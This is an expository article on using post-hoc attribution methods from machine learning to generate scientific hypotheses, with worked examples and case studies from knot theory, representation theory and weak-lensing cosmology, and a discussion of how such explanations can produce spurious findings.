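# Post-hoc explanation as a tool for scientific discovery: case studies and the risk of spurious findings

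## From a trained model to a scientific hypothesis

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs come close to the known answers. The inputs, or *features*, may be the pixels of an image, the bonds of a molecule or a list of blood values. The output is a prediction, for instance that a molecule will stop a bacterium from growing. Some of these models predict better than any existing theory, but a scientist who inspects one finds only the tuned numbers. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils. One is a straight line with a slope of 0.77, which means that one extra point in the subject Portuguese goes with 0.77 extra points in mathematics. The other is a neural network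 that uses every recorded attribute of each pupil. It predicts better (a mean squared error of 8.9 against 16.0), but no single number inside it corresponds to anything about pupils.

*Post-hoc explanation* is an attempt to get around this. After a model is trained, a separate method computes an explanation of its predictions. The explanation is usually an *attribution*, which gives each feature a score meant to measure how much it mattered to a prediction. When the features are the pixels of an image, the scores form a picture called a *saliency map*. Much of the early interest was practical. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and Singh (2016) wanted explanations that would help people decide whether to rely on a classifier.

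Scientists have since also used the same scores as clues about nature. This practice has contributed to theorems, a new cosmological statistic and antibiotic candidates. It can also produce *spurious findings*, which are false claims about the world that an explanation suggests.

### The procedure

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure for mathematicians, and its steps apply to other sciences with little change. Its toy example is the convex polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Suppose nobody knew what determines the number of faces.

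1. Collect data: generate many polyhedra and record the vertices, edges, volume, surface area and faces of each.
2. Train a model to predict the number of faces from the other four quantities.
3. Confirm that it predicts held-out cases, meaning polyhedra that played no part in training.
4. Compute an attribution for each of the four inputs.
5. Read the scores as a pattern. Here volume and surface area would score about zero, while vertices and edges would not.
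6. State a hypothesis: faces = edges − vertices + 2, which is Euler's formula.
7. Test it by other means, in this case by proving it.

In practice, people repeat this loop several times. Above-chance accuracy on the held-out check in step 3 is evidence of a relationship, but a model that fails the check may have been too weak to capture a relationship that exists.

Step 1 limits every later step because, as Davies and colleagues point out, the results hold only for the distribution that supplied the examples. Suppose every polyhedron in the sample happened to have only triangular faces. The number of faces would then always be two-thirds of the number of edges, so a model could predict it perfectly from edges alone. A correct attribution for that model would give vertices a score of zero. The resulting hypothesis would fail for a cube, which has 12 edges and 6 faces, not the predicted 8.

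In steps 4 to 6, the work passes from the attribution method to the scientist. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, separates *what* data the model relied on, which an attribution method can identify, from *why* those data matter, which the scientist has to work out. If the scores match what the field already knows, they reveal nothing new, though they may increase trust in the model. A mismatch is worth investigating, assuming the model has learned something real. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommend trying a simple, readable model first, since it often does as well as a deep network on structured mathematical data.

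### How the methods score a feature

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for one input and $x_i$ for its $i$-th feature.

The *gradient* is the rate at which the prediction changes when feature $i$ moves slightly and everything else stays put:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Many users take the absolute value of the gradient. The method takes little compute, but it can miss a very important feature if the function is flat at the input being explained.

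*Input times gradient* multiplies that rate by the feature's value, $\phi_i = x_i \,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. This amounts to extending the local slope in a straight line back to zero.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Features take the place of players. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the model has only the features in the set $S$, and let $d$ be the number of features. Then

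$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to a given set, and the fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could be added. The scores always add up to the full prediction minus the prediction with no features present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized the idea under the name SHAP.

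Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the user has to choose what "absent" means. The user can replace the feature with a fixed *baseline* value or average over values from the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

LIME, Ribeiro and Singh's method, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

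*Permutation importance* describes a whole dataset instead of one prediction, and it needs the true outcomes $Y$. The recipe is to shuffle one feature's values among the examples and measure how much the model's error $L$ rises:

$$\text{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others.

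### A worked example

The model $f = 2a + bc$ predicts 3 at $a = b = c = 1$ and 0 at a baseline of $a = b = c = 0$.

The gradient is 2 for $a$, $c = 1$ for $b$, and $b = 1$ for $c$. Every input equals 1, so input times gradient gives the same scores, (2, 1, 1). They sum to 4, one more than the prediction.

To compute the Shapley values, we start with all three features at zero and switch them on one at a time, in each of the six possible orders.

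| Order | $a$ adds | $b$ adds | $c$ adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The result is (2, 0.5, 0.5), which sums to 3.

The two methods differ only in how they treat the term $bc$. The gradient method evaluates each feature with the other already at 1, where the product depends fully on that feature. It therefore gives each of $b$ and $c$ full credit for the product, counting one unit of prediction twice. In general, with a zero baseline, it counts a product of $k$ different features $k$ times. The Shapley calculation gives the unit to whichever of $b$ and $c$ is added second, and averaging over the orders splits it evenly.

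Both answers are correct, but they address different questions about the same function. A scientist who reads off a ranking will conclude from one that $a$ matters twice as much as $b$, and from the other that it matters four times as much.

Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this for a bare product of two features, and the same change works here. If the baseline for $b$ is 1 instead of 0, $b$ never changes, and the Shapley values become (2, 0, 1), even though the model and its prediction are the same as before. LIME can give either of the earlier answers. With very small alterations around the input, its coefficients approach the gradient, (2, 1, 1). *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* also reports that the two are close in experiments on optimisation problems. A linear fit that gives equal weight to all eight ways of switching the features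 on and off has slopes (2, 0.5, 0.5).

### Three claims an attribution may seem to support

If feature $j$ gets a high score, a reader might conclude that the model uses $j$, that $j$ is associated with the outcome in the world, or that changing $j$ would change the outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these conclusions by stating the conditions under which each would be false.

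The claim that the model uses feature $j$ is false if the same function can be written without $j$, so that $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every input. Its truth depends only on the function, not on any fact about the world. An explanation offered in support of the claim therefore needs *faithfulness*, the degree to which it correctly describes what the model computes. A post-hoc explanation can fall short of this because it is calculated separately from the prediction. This problem motivates *self-attributing models*, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of terms, each computed from a known subset of the input features. Even with a sound method, a Shapley value of zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

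The claim of association is false if knowing $j$ tells one nothing about the outcome. Inferring association from the model also requires the model to be a good stand-in for the *data-generating process*, which is whatever produces the outcomes. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give a small example where this inference fails. The outcome is pure noise with variance 1, $X_1$ is an unrelated noise variable with the same variance, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model is $f = x_1 - x_2$. On real data the two inputs cancel, so the model always predicts zero and has a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling $X_1$ stops them from cancelling and raises the error to 3. The permutation importance of $X_1$ is therefore 2, although $X_1$ has nothing to do with the outcome. The score correctly shows that the function depends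 on $x_1$, but it comes from combinations of inputs that never occur in real data.

"Associated" also needs defining. It can mean that a feature predicts the outcome on its own, or that it improves the prediction once other features are known, and no single importance score can cover both senses. If an outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, each coin alone is useless for predicting it, but the two together predict it perfectly. Conversely, a noisy copy of a useful feature predicts the outcome well on its own but adds nothing once the original is known.

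With enough care, researchers can use a trained model to estimate an association. Before examining their network, Freiesleben and colleagues specify that they want to know the expected mathematics grade of a pupil with a given Portuguese grade. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates the expected mathematics grade given everything in the records, so averaging its predictions over pupils who share a Portuguese grade estimates the answer. The error bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20) and wide outside that range, where there are few pupils. The bands rest on the assumption that the learning algorithm would be right on average over many training sets, which Freiesleben and colleagues concede nobody can check.

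The causal claim, that changing $j$ would change the outcome, is false if no intervention on $j$ alters the distribution of outcomes. Even perfect prediction of the outcome does not establish this claim. A barometer reading predicts rain, but moving the needle does not cause it. A model can also miss a real cause. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which $X$ determines $M$ and $M$ determines $Y$. A model that sees both $X$ and $M$ can predict $Y$ from $M$ alone and give $X$ a score of zero, although $X$ is a cause of $Y$. A causal conclusion also requires a link between observing a value and imposing it, which randomisation can supply. If an experimenter assigns the values of $j$ by chance, covering every value of interest, then association and causation coincide. Without an experiment, researchers have to make assumptions about what causes what and defend them.

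I think much of the confusion comes from the fact that attribution methods look like experiments.

Perturbation-based explanation methods change a model's input and record how the prediction changes. They alter only the number given to the model, while the patient or molecule it describes stays the same. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found a widespread tendency in business research to interpret a feature's relationship to the prediction as its relationship to the actual outcome.

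### Proposing a hypothesis and confirming one

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind should be used to propose hypotheses, never to validate them. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more hopeful and argue that these explanations can help scientists understand real phenomena, not only models, provided scientists make the results testable, as they would any other scientific explanation. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, go further and expect that scientists will extract mechanisms from trained models by combining explanation with causal reasoning, but they warn that a post-hoc account can give a false sense of understanding.

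The school-grades analysis starts from a fixed question about association and attaches an error estimate to the answer. It looks like a counterexample to the strict view, since it draws a conclusion about pupils from a model. But researchers more often compute scores for every feature and then devise an explanation for the highest ones, and there the strict view seems right. They have already used the scores to choose the hypothesis, so citing them again in its support adds no evidence.

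Attributions can meet a much looser standard when they are used to generate hypotheses. An unfaithful attribution may happen to suggest a true hypothesis, and a faithful one may reflect an accident of the sample, but a good enough test will separate true hypotheses from false ones in both cases. Mathematics has the best test available, because a proof holds regardless of what the network computed.

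## Mathematics: attributions that led to theorems

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Topologists tell knots apart by computing *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however the string is pulled. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the *signature*, which is a whole number. Others are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural *hyperbolic* geometry, a curved one in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the volume and other measurements of this space are also invariants. Before 2021 nobody knew of a relation between the signature and this geometry. Davies and colleagues, a group of machine-learning researchers and mathematicians, suspected one existed and trained a neural network to look for it.

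### From a dozen measurements to one

The inputs were about a dozen geometric invariants, and the target was the signature. The network was small and generic, with three layers of 300 units. On held-out knots it gave the right signature 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2. (The signature of a knot is always even, so 2 is the smallest possible error.)

To find out which inputs mattered, the group used gradient saliency, in a version that differentiates the network's error $L$ instead of its prediction. The score of input $i$ is the average size of that derivative over all knots $x$ in the dataset $X$:

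$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Three inputs stood out, all describing the *cusp*, the region close to the knot. The surface of a thin tube around the string is a torus. The hyperbolic geometry makes this torus flat, so it unrolls onto the plane as a repeating pattern. A trip once around the string (a *meridian*) becomes a straight shift in the plane, represented by a complex number $\mu$. A trip once along the string (a *longitude*) becomes another shift, $\lambda$, which is a real number by convention. The three inputs were the real and imaginary parts of $\mu$, and $\lambda$.

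The saliency scores described only that one network. To learn something about knots, the group trained a second network on the three cusp quantities alone, and it performed as well as the first. So those three quantities are enough to recover nearly everything the first network had extracted. The other inputs may still carry some of the same information, since invariants of the same geometry tend to be correlated.

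At this point the group had three numbers and no formula. The mathematicians worked out how the numbers might combine into something with a geometric meaning, and defined the *natural slope* of a knot $K$:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu).$$

The definition describes a straight path on the flat torus that leaves the meridian at a right angle and ends when it next meets the meridian. The path's total displacement is $\lambda - s\mu$, one longitude minus some multiple $s$ of the meridian. Since this displacement is perpendicular to $\mu$, the ratio $(\lambda - s\mu)/\mu$ has real part zero, which gives $s = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$. The multiple need not be a whole number, because the path may end at a different point of the meridian from where it began.

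When the group plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. For example, if $\lambda = 8$ and $\mu = 1 + i$, then $\lambda/\mu = 4 - 4i$, so the slope is 4 and the predicted signature is 2. A linear model with the slope as its only input also reached 78%.

### A false conjecture that the data supported

The next step was a statement about all hyperbolic knots. Writing $\sigma$ for the signature and vol for the hyperbolic volume, the group conjectured that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for every such knot,

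$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2.$$

In other words, the volume limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. Several large datasets supported this, including one of the roughly 1.7 million knots with at most 16 crossings and another of about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings.

The conjecture is false. The group found counterexamples among knots made from *braids*, which are strands that cross in a prescribed order and whose ends are then joined. They crossed two neighbouring strands three to ten times in a row, did the same for further pairs, and repeated the whole sequence up to ten times. This produced about 36,000 knots, none with more than 60 crossings. The knots in the random dataset had bigger diagrams than that, so the earlier data missed the counterexamples because they lacked this unusual kind of knot, not because their knots were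 too simple.

The earlier support from two million knots also deserves less weight because no finite dataset could strictly have refuted the conjecture. Large enough constants would accommodate any finite set of knots, so a refutation requires an infinite family whose discrepancy eventually exceeds $c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$, however large the constants are.

The group repaired the statement by adding another geometric invariant, the *injectivity radius* inj, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed geodesic (a loop that is locally as straight as possible). They then proved that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

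$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

On their data, $c$ must be at least 0.23392, and they think 0.3 may be enough. They also proved a version that replaces the factor $\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$ with a correction based on the short geodesics. One consequence is a link to four-dimensional topology, where the natural slope constrains surfaces that have the knot as their boundary.

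The repaired theorem shows why the data were misleading. If the injectivity radii of a collection of knots all stay above some fixed $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is at most $(c/\varepsilon^3)\,\text{vol}(K)$, so the original conjecture holds for that collection, with $c_1 = c/\varepsilon^3$ and any positive $c_2$. Only a family of knots whose injectivity radii shrink towards zero can violate the conjecture. Davies and colleagues report that the radius tends not to get very small, even for knots of large volume, so an ordinary sample contains little evidence that the conjecture is false.

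Injectivity radius was among the next most salient inputs after the cusp quantities, but it looked dispensable in the retraining experiments because dropping it did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy and the saliency score are both averages over a dataset, so a quantity that matters a great deal for a few rare knots can have almost no effect on either.

The first conjecture was therefore a spurious finding, even though the attribution had picked out quantities that do predict the signature. The mistake was to extend a pattern from the sampled knots to all knots, and mathematicians discovered it only when they deliberately looked for counterexamples.

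### Permutations and hypercubes

The team's other case comes from representation theory, which uses linear algebra to study symmetry. The *symmetric group* $S_N$ consists of all rearrangements of $N$ items. Two suitable rearrangements define a *Bruhat interval*, a graph of the rearrangements between them, with edges for swaps of two items. The pair also has a *Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial*, which helps describe the representations of $S_N$. For the pair 1234 and 3412, this polynomial is $1 + q$.

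In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the graph determines the polynomial, even without the labels on its nodes and edges. This is the *combinatorial invariance conjecture*. The problem is difficult partly because the interesting graphs are too large to understand by looking at them. The largest in $S_9$ has 362,880 nodes.

Davies and colleagues trained a network that operates on graphs to predict the polynomial's coefficients from unlabelled intervals. Its accuracy suggested that the conjecture was true. They then computed a gradient score for each node, kept the nodes in the top 1%, and looked up which swaps the edges between them represented. Among these edges, swaps involving the first or last item, called *extremal reflections*, were more common than in the intervals as a whole, and swaps of adjacent items were less common. The effect appeared in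 predictions of the higher coefficients (those of $q^3$ and $q^4$) and persisted over ten retrainings. The network had never received the edge labels, which cannot be reconstructed from an unlabelled graph.

By puzzling over this, the mathematicians found a way to split an interval into two parts. One is a *hypercube*, the analogue of a cube in any number of dimensions, spanned by a set of extremal edges. The other has the shape of an interval in the smaller group $S_{N-1}$. They proved that every interval has a canonical decomposition of this kind, and they proved a formula that computes the polynomial from it. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022) is the journal account.

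This does not quite prove combinatorial invariance, because the canonical decomposition follows the extremal reflections, which can't be identified without the labels. An unlabelled graph can have many hypercube decompositions, with no indication of which is canonical. The group therefore conjectured that the formula gives the right polynomial for *any* of them, which would make the labels unnecessary. They checked this on all roughly 3 million intervals in the groups up to $S_7$, and on more than 130,000 from $S_8$ and $S_9$. Given the experience with knots, these checks are best treated as a reason to look for a proof.

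### How much did the network contribute?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argued that the significance of this work had been "significantly overstated". He breaks the knot theory project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in two of them, training the network and reducing its inputs to three. People chose the invariants, defined the slope, suspected the counterexamples and proved the theorem. The relation itself is also simple. With $\mu = a + bi$ it reads

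$$\sigma \approx \frac{\lambda a}{2(a^2 + b^2)}.$$

The dataset has nearly three million examples with a dozen inputs each, of which three matter. For this problem, Davis sees no reason to prefer a network with 200,000 parameters to conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model.

He is probably right, though the simplest statistics could have missed part of the pattern. A knot and its mirror image have opposite signatures and opposite values of $a$, but the same $\lambda$ and $b$. In a dataset that includes every knot along with its mirror image, $\lambda$ and $b$ would therefore each have a correlation of exactly zero with the signature, even though the formula depends on them. A table of correlations would have identified only $a$. A method that allows for interactions between inputs, not necessarily a deep network, would have done better.

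This objection is mostly about the choice of model. A support vector machine would also have needed some way of ranking its inputs, and the mathematicians would then have had the same three numbers to work with. The procedure of training a model and finding which inputs it relies on is still valid, but it could have been done with less computation.

Davis withdraws the objection for the representation theory result, where the inputs are enormous graphs and the relation is complicated. But he points out that mathematical knowledge still entered at almost every stage. The researchers designed the network to resemble known algorithms for the polynomials, and its accuracy depended heavily on its input. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient, when the input was the plain interval, and from 95.6% to 99% when it was a subgraph that earlier mathematical work had suggested.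 Davis would like to know how many other representations the group tried without success.

Davis also objects more broadly to the phrase "guiding intuition". In his view, the networks mainly marked many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying, which is useful but is not what mathematicians mean by intuition. That description fits the knot case well but fits the extremal reflections less well, because they were not on anyone's list of candidates. Davis grants that the network in that case supplied information the mathematicians had not anticipated. The extremal reflections are therefore better evidence for attribution as a source of ideas, although the knot theorem is easier to explain.

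### The conjecture after 2021

Other mathematicians have since worked with hypercube decompositions. In *Kazhdan–Lusztig R-polynomials, combinatorial invariance, and hypercube decompositions*, Brenti and Marietti used the canonical decompositions to compute a related family of polynomials and conjectured that their formula holds more widely. In May 2026, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* still described combinatorial invariance as an open conjecture that would follow from another conjecture about all hypercube decompositions.

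On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a manuscript, written by one of its unreleased models, that presents a proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture. The manuscript is part of the large collection announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) treat the conjecture as resolved. They had just narrowed the ways invariance could fail for intervals of length 13, the first length not yet covered for symmetric groups, and they note that the OpenAI result subsumes their theorem. The conjecture was the main motivation for an algorithm that Caselli and Marietti (2026) had been developing, and they leave the status of the proof open in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*.

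Some related questions remain open. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) study a stronger conjecture that breaks intervals into smaller pieces, and they list it as unsettled. Invariance also does not by itself imply the hypercube conjecture of 2021. Invariance means that the unlabelled graph determines the polynomial, whereas the hypercube conjecture is that one particular formula computes it from any decomposition.

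### What attribution still offers

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model. The release covered 372 of them, and OpenAI counts 63% of those as fully solved. With such a system, a mathematician with a precise conjecture may have little reason to train a small network and study its gradients. The knot theory project began without one. Nobody could have asked a machine to prove a theorem about the natural slope, because nobody had defined it. Attribution helped because it narrowed a vague suspicion about a dozen quantities to a question about three.

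AI agents can now do this exploratory work too. In PatternMiner, a system built by Zeng and colleagues, a language model generates examples, trains small models on them, interprets those models, states conjectures and searches for counterexamples. One run, which resembles the knot story on a smaller scale, concerned *Kronecker coefficients*, whole numbers assigned to triples of *partitions* of $n$, the ways of writing $n$ as a sum. The agent trained decision trees to predict when a coefficient is zero, and the importance scores were concentrated on the largest part of each partition. This led the agent to a condition that mathematicians already knew. When each largest part is subtracted from $n$, the coefficient is zero if one of the three results exceeds the sum of the other two. For example, with $n = 10$ and largest parts 9, 9 and 6, the results are 1, 1 and 4, so the coefficient is zero.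 The agent then tried to extend the condition to the two largest parts, but a counterexample refuted the extension.

Zeng and colleagues list this kind of rediscovery among the system's weaknesses, along with interpretations that never lead to a concise conjecture. They also ran a small experiment to test whether looking inside a model helps. Two agents saw the same predictions from a trained network and had to write a mathematical rule for choosing a valid swap in a permutation. One also saw how the predictions changed when the researchers transplanted the output of an internal component from one example to another. Its rule worked on 214 of 249 unseen pairs of examples, compared with 174 for the other agent's rule. This is one comparison on one problem, and the extra evidence came from intervening on the network's internals rather than scoring its inputs.

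Understanding a pattern is also a separate aim from knowing that it holds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes recent papers from AI laboratories as "almost impenetrable to human minds", and Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, went through 38 of the 372 problem families in the OpenAI release just to extract ideas that people might reuse. The natural slope, by contrast, can be written in one line, and a topologist can draw it on a torus.

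## Cosmology: attribution methods that give opposite answers

Cosmologists cannot settle a conjecture with a proof and have only one universe to observe, but they can simulate many universes with properties they choose and train a neural network to recover those properties from a map of the simulated sky. Two groups have tried to learn from such networks. The first inspected a network's filters and found a new statistic, which astronomers have since applied to real data. The second ran seven attribution methods on one network and got contradictory answers about which parts of the sky mattered.

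### Weak lensing maps

Most of the matter in the universe is invisible, but its gravity bends light. When light from a distant galaxy passes a concentration of matter, the galaxy's image stretches slightly. The stretch is at most about one per cent, and galaxies already vary in shape, so astronomers average over many of them. From these averages they reconstruct a *weak lensing map*. Each pixel holds the *convergence* $\kappa$, which measures how much matter lies along that line of sight compared with the cosmic average. It is positive where there is more matter than average and negative where there is less.

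The large underdense regions are *voids*, and the densest objects are *clusters* of galaxies. A *peak* is a pixel with a higher $\kappa$ than all its neighbours. The highest peaks mostly come from single massive clusters, while lower ones tend to come from unrelated structures that happen to line up.

Cosmologists use these maps to estimate two numbers. One is $\Omega_m$, the density of matter as a fraction of the critical density (the total density at which space is flat). The other is $\sigma_8$, which measures how clumpy the matter is by the typical size of density fluctuations in spheres with a radius of about 37 million light years. The two are hard to separate because a universe with more matter and less clumpiness gives a similar map, so cosmologists often quote the combination $S_8 = \sigma_8\sqrt{\Omega_m/0.3}$.

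The variety of galaxy shapes leaves random errors in the map, called *shape noise*. In a pixel of area $A$ its typical size is

$$\sigma_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{\sigma_\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\,n_g A}},$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the typical natural elongation of a galaxy (about 0.4) and $n_g$ is the number of galaxies per unit area. Four times as many galaxies halve the noise.

The usual analysis reduces a map to a *summary statistic*, such as the power spectrum (the strength of the fluctuations at each scale) or a count of peaks by height. The power spectrum would capture all the information in the map if the fluctuations were Gaussian, as they nearly were in the early universe. Gravity has since pulled matter into clusters and emptied the voids, so the power spectrum now misses some of the information, and nobody knows which statistic would capture all of it. With a network that takes the whole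 map as input, researchers don't have to choose one.

### A statistic read off a network's filters

Ribli, Pataki and Csabai (2018), in *An improved cosmological parameter inference scheme motivated by deep learning*, trained a convolutional network on simulated maps from about a hundred universes with different values of $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called *filters*, across the image, and at each position it multiplies the filter by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. On new noiseless maps, the network's errors were roughly half those of peak counting.

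To find out why, the group looked directly at filters instead of computing an attribution. They trained a second network with larger first-layer filters, which make patterns easier to see, and picked out the most interpretable of the 32. One was close to a discrete Laplace operator, which subtracts the surrounding pixels from the central one. Another resembled a Roberts cross, an old image-processing filter that measures slope by taking differences between diagonal neighbours. Both suggested that the network was using the steepness of peaks.

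In its simplest form, the steepness of a peak is four times its value minus the sum of the four adjacent pixels. Counting peaks by height treats two peaks of height 0.08 as identical, even if their steepness differs. If the pixels adjacent to the first are all 0.06, its steepness is 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08. If those adjacent to the second are all 0.07, its steepness is 0.04.

The group then estimated $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ without the network. They located peaks as before, made a histogram of the peaks' steepness, and compared it with the average histogram from each simulated universe. They took their estimates from the best match. The errors on noiseless maps, multiplied by 1,000, were as follows.

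| Method | Error in $\Omega_m$ | Error in $\sigma_8$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak height | 11.2 | 22.8 |
| Neural network | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Peak steepness, Laplace filter | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Peak steepness, Roberts cross | 4.3 | 9.7 |

This is a strong test of the idea because it doesn't depend on having understood the network. A filter in the first layer might have little effect on the output, and someone who picks the most interpretable of 32 filters could easily be fooling themselves. But if the steepness of peaks carried no more information than their height, counting by steepness would not have cut the errors by more than half. So the claim about the maps holds up whether or not steepness explains the network's own accuracy. (The result makes that more plausible, but other layers could be doing something else entirely.)

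The win over the network is less impressive than it looks, because the matching procedure chooses among the simulated universes and the correct answer is always among its candidates, whereas the network has to produce a number on a continuous scale. The comparison between height and steepness is fair, since both use the same matching. The usefulness of steepness was not a complete surprise, as Ribli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ affect peak profiles.

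Noise reduces the gain. The network learned its filters from noiseless maps, and they amplify pixel-to-pixel errors. The group therefore kept the idea of measuring steepness but switched to Sobel filters, which measure slopes over a wider area. At 26 galaxies per square arcminute, about the density the group expected from the next surveys, using steepness lowered the error in $\Omega_m$ from 19.6 to 14.8 and the error in $\sigma_8$ from 34.5 to 30.9. At 8 galaxies per square arcminute, the error in $\Omega_m$ fell from 43.9 to 30.3 and the error in $\sigma_8$ from 64.4 to 56.7.

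Other cosmologists have since studied peak steepness. *The Weak Lensing Peak Statistics in the Mocks by the inverse-Gaussianization Method* (2020) included steepness among its tests and noted that it is sensitive to pixel size and smoothing. In *Weak lensing peak statistics*, Li, Liu and Fan (2023) ran their own simulations and again found steepness more sensitive than height to the two parameters, though the advantage shrinks as noise grows. In their theory for high peaks, the difference comes partly from matter elsewhere along the line of sight and partly from how cluster density profiles depend on cosmology.

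Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply peak steepness to real observations, in *First application of weak lensing peak steepness statistics to HSC Y1 data*, and they credit the network study as their inspiration. They used about 57 square degrees of usable sky from a survey with the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, and combined peak height with steepness to get $S_8 = 0.76^{+0.08}_{-0.07}$, in line with other analyses of the survey. In their simulated tests, adding steepness helped mainly by giving a much tighter estimate of how concentrated the matter in clusters is. The real clusters came out about one standard deviation less concentrated than simulations without gas physics predict. This difference is at best a hint, but it could mean that energy from black holes pushes gas outwards.

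### Seven attribution methods on one network

Reading filters leaves out how the rest of the network uses them. Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* and turn to attribution, which traces each pixel's influence to the output. Their network has 18 convolutional layers and estimates $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ from maps 3.5 degrees across. It was worth explaining because it captured information that standard statistics missed. Adding its output to the power spectrum, peak counts and three measures of the map's shape shrank the region of plausible parameter values by about 20%, both with and without noise.

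Two of their methods were the gradient and input times gradient. The other five start from the output and pass a score backwards through the layers according to special rules:

- *Guided backpropagation* computes a gradient but throws away negative values at each step.
- *Deconvnet* runs a reversed copy of the network.
- *Deep Taylor decomposition* shares out each neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, using a straight-line approximation of each layer.
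- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) shares out the score according to the weights. The group tried two versions. LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately, and LRP-ε is nearly the same as input times gradient for this network.

The saliency maps differed in which regions they marked as most important. Three methods (guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ) highlighted dense regions around peaks. Three others (gradient, input times gradient and LRP-ε) gave their highest scores to underdense regions around local minima. Deconvnet produced a checkerboard pattern with little relation to the input map.

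### The parameter randomisation test

To choose between the methods, the group used a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers destroys what it learned but keeps its architecture. The test compares the saliency maps a method produces for the trained and randomised networks, using the same input image. If the two maps look alike, the method cannot be showing what the network learned.

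For a linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation and the gradient passes the test. An edge detector is a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any network, yet Adebayo and colleagues showed that its output closely resembles some popular saliency maps. A person who sees a bird's outline may well accept it as the reason a network recognised a bird. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks in experiments on photographs and small images, the gradient changed, as it should, but guided backpropagation gave practically the same map however much of the network they randomised.

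With input times gradient, the outline of the bird in the photographs remained visible after many layers were randomised, but the correlation between signed scores dropped to about zero. A two-feature example shows how both can happen. Suppose the input is (10, 0.1). With weights (1, −2) the scores are (10, −0.2), and with unrelated weights (−0.5, 3) they are (−5, 0.3). The signs flip, but the first feature's score is by far the larger in absolute value both times because its input is much larger.

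Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues randomised all the weights of their network and measured the correlation between the two saliency maps:

| Method | What it highlighted | Correlation with the randomised network's map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Underdense regions | −0.002 |
| Input times gradient | Underdense regions | −0.003 |
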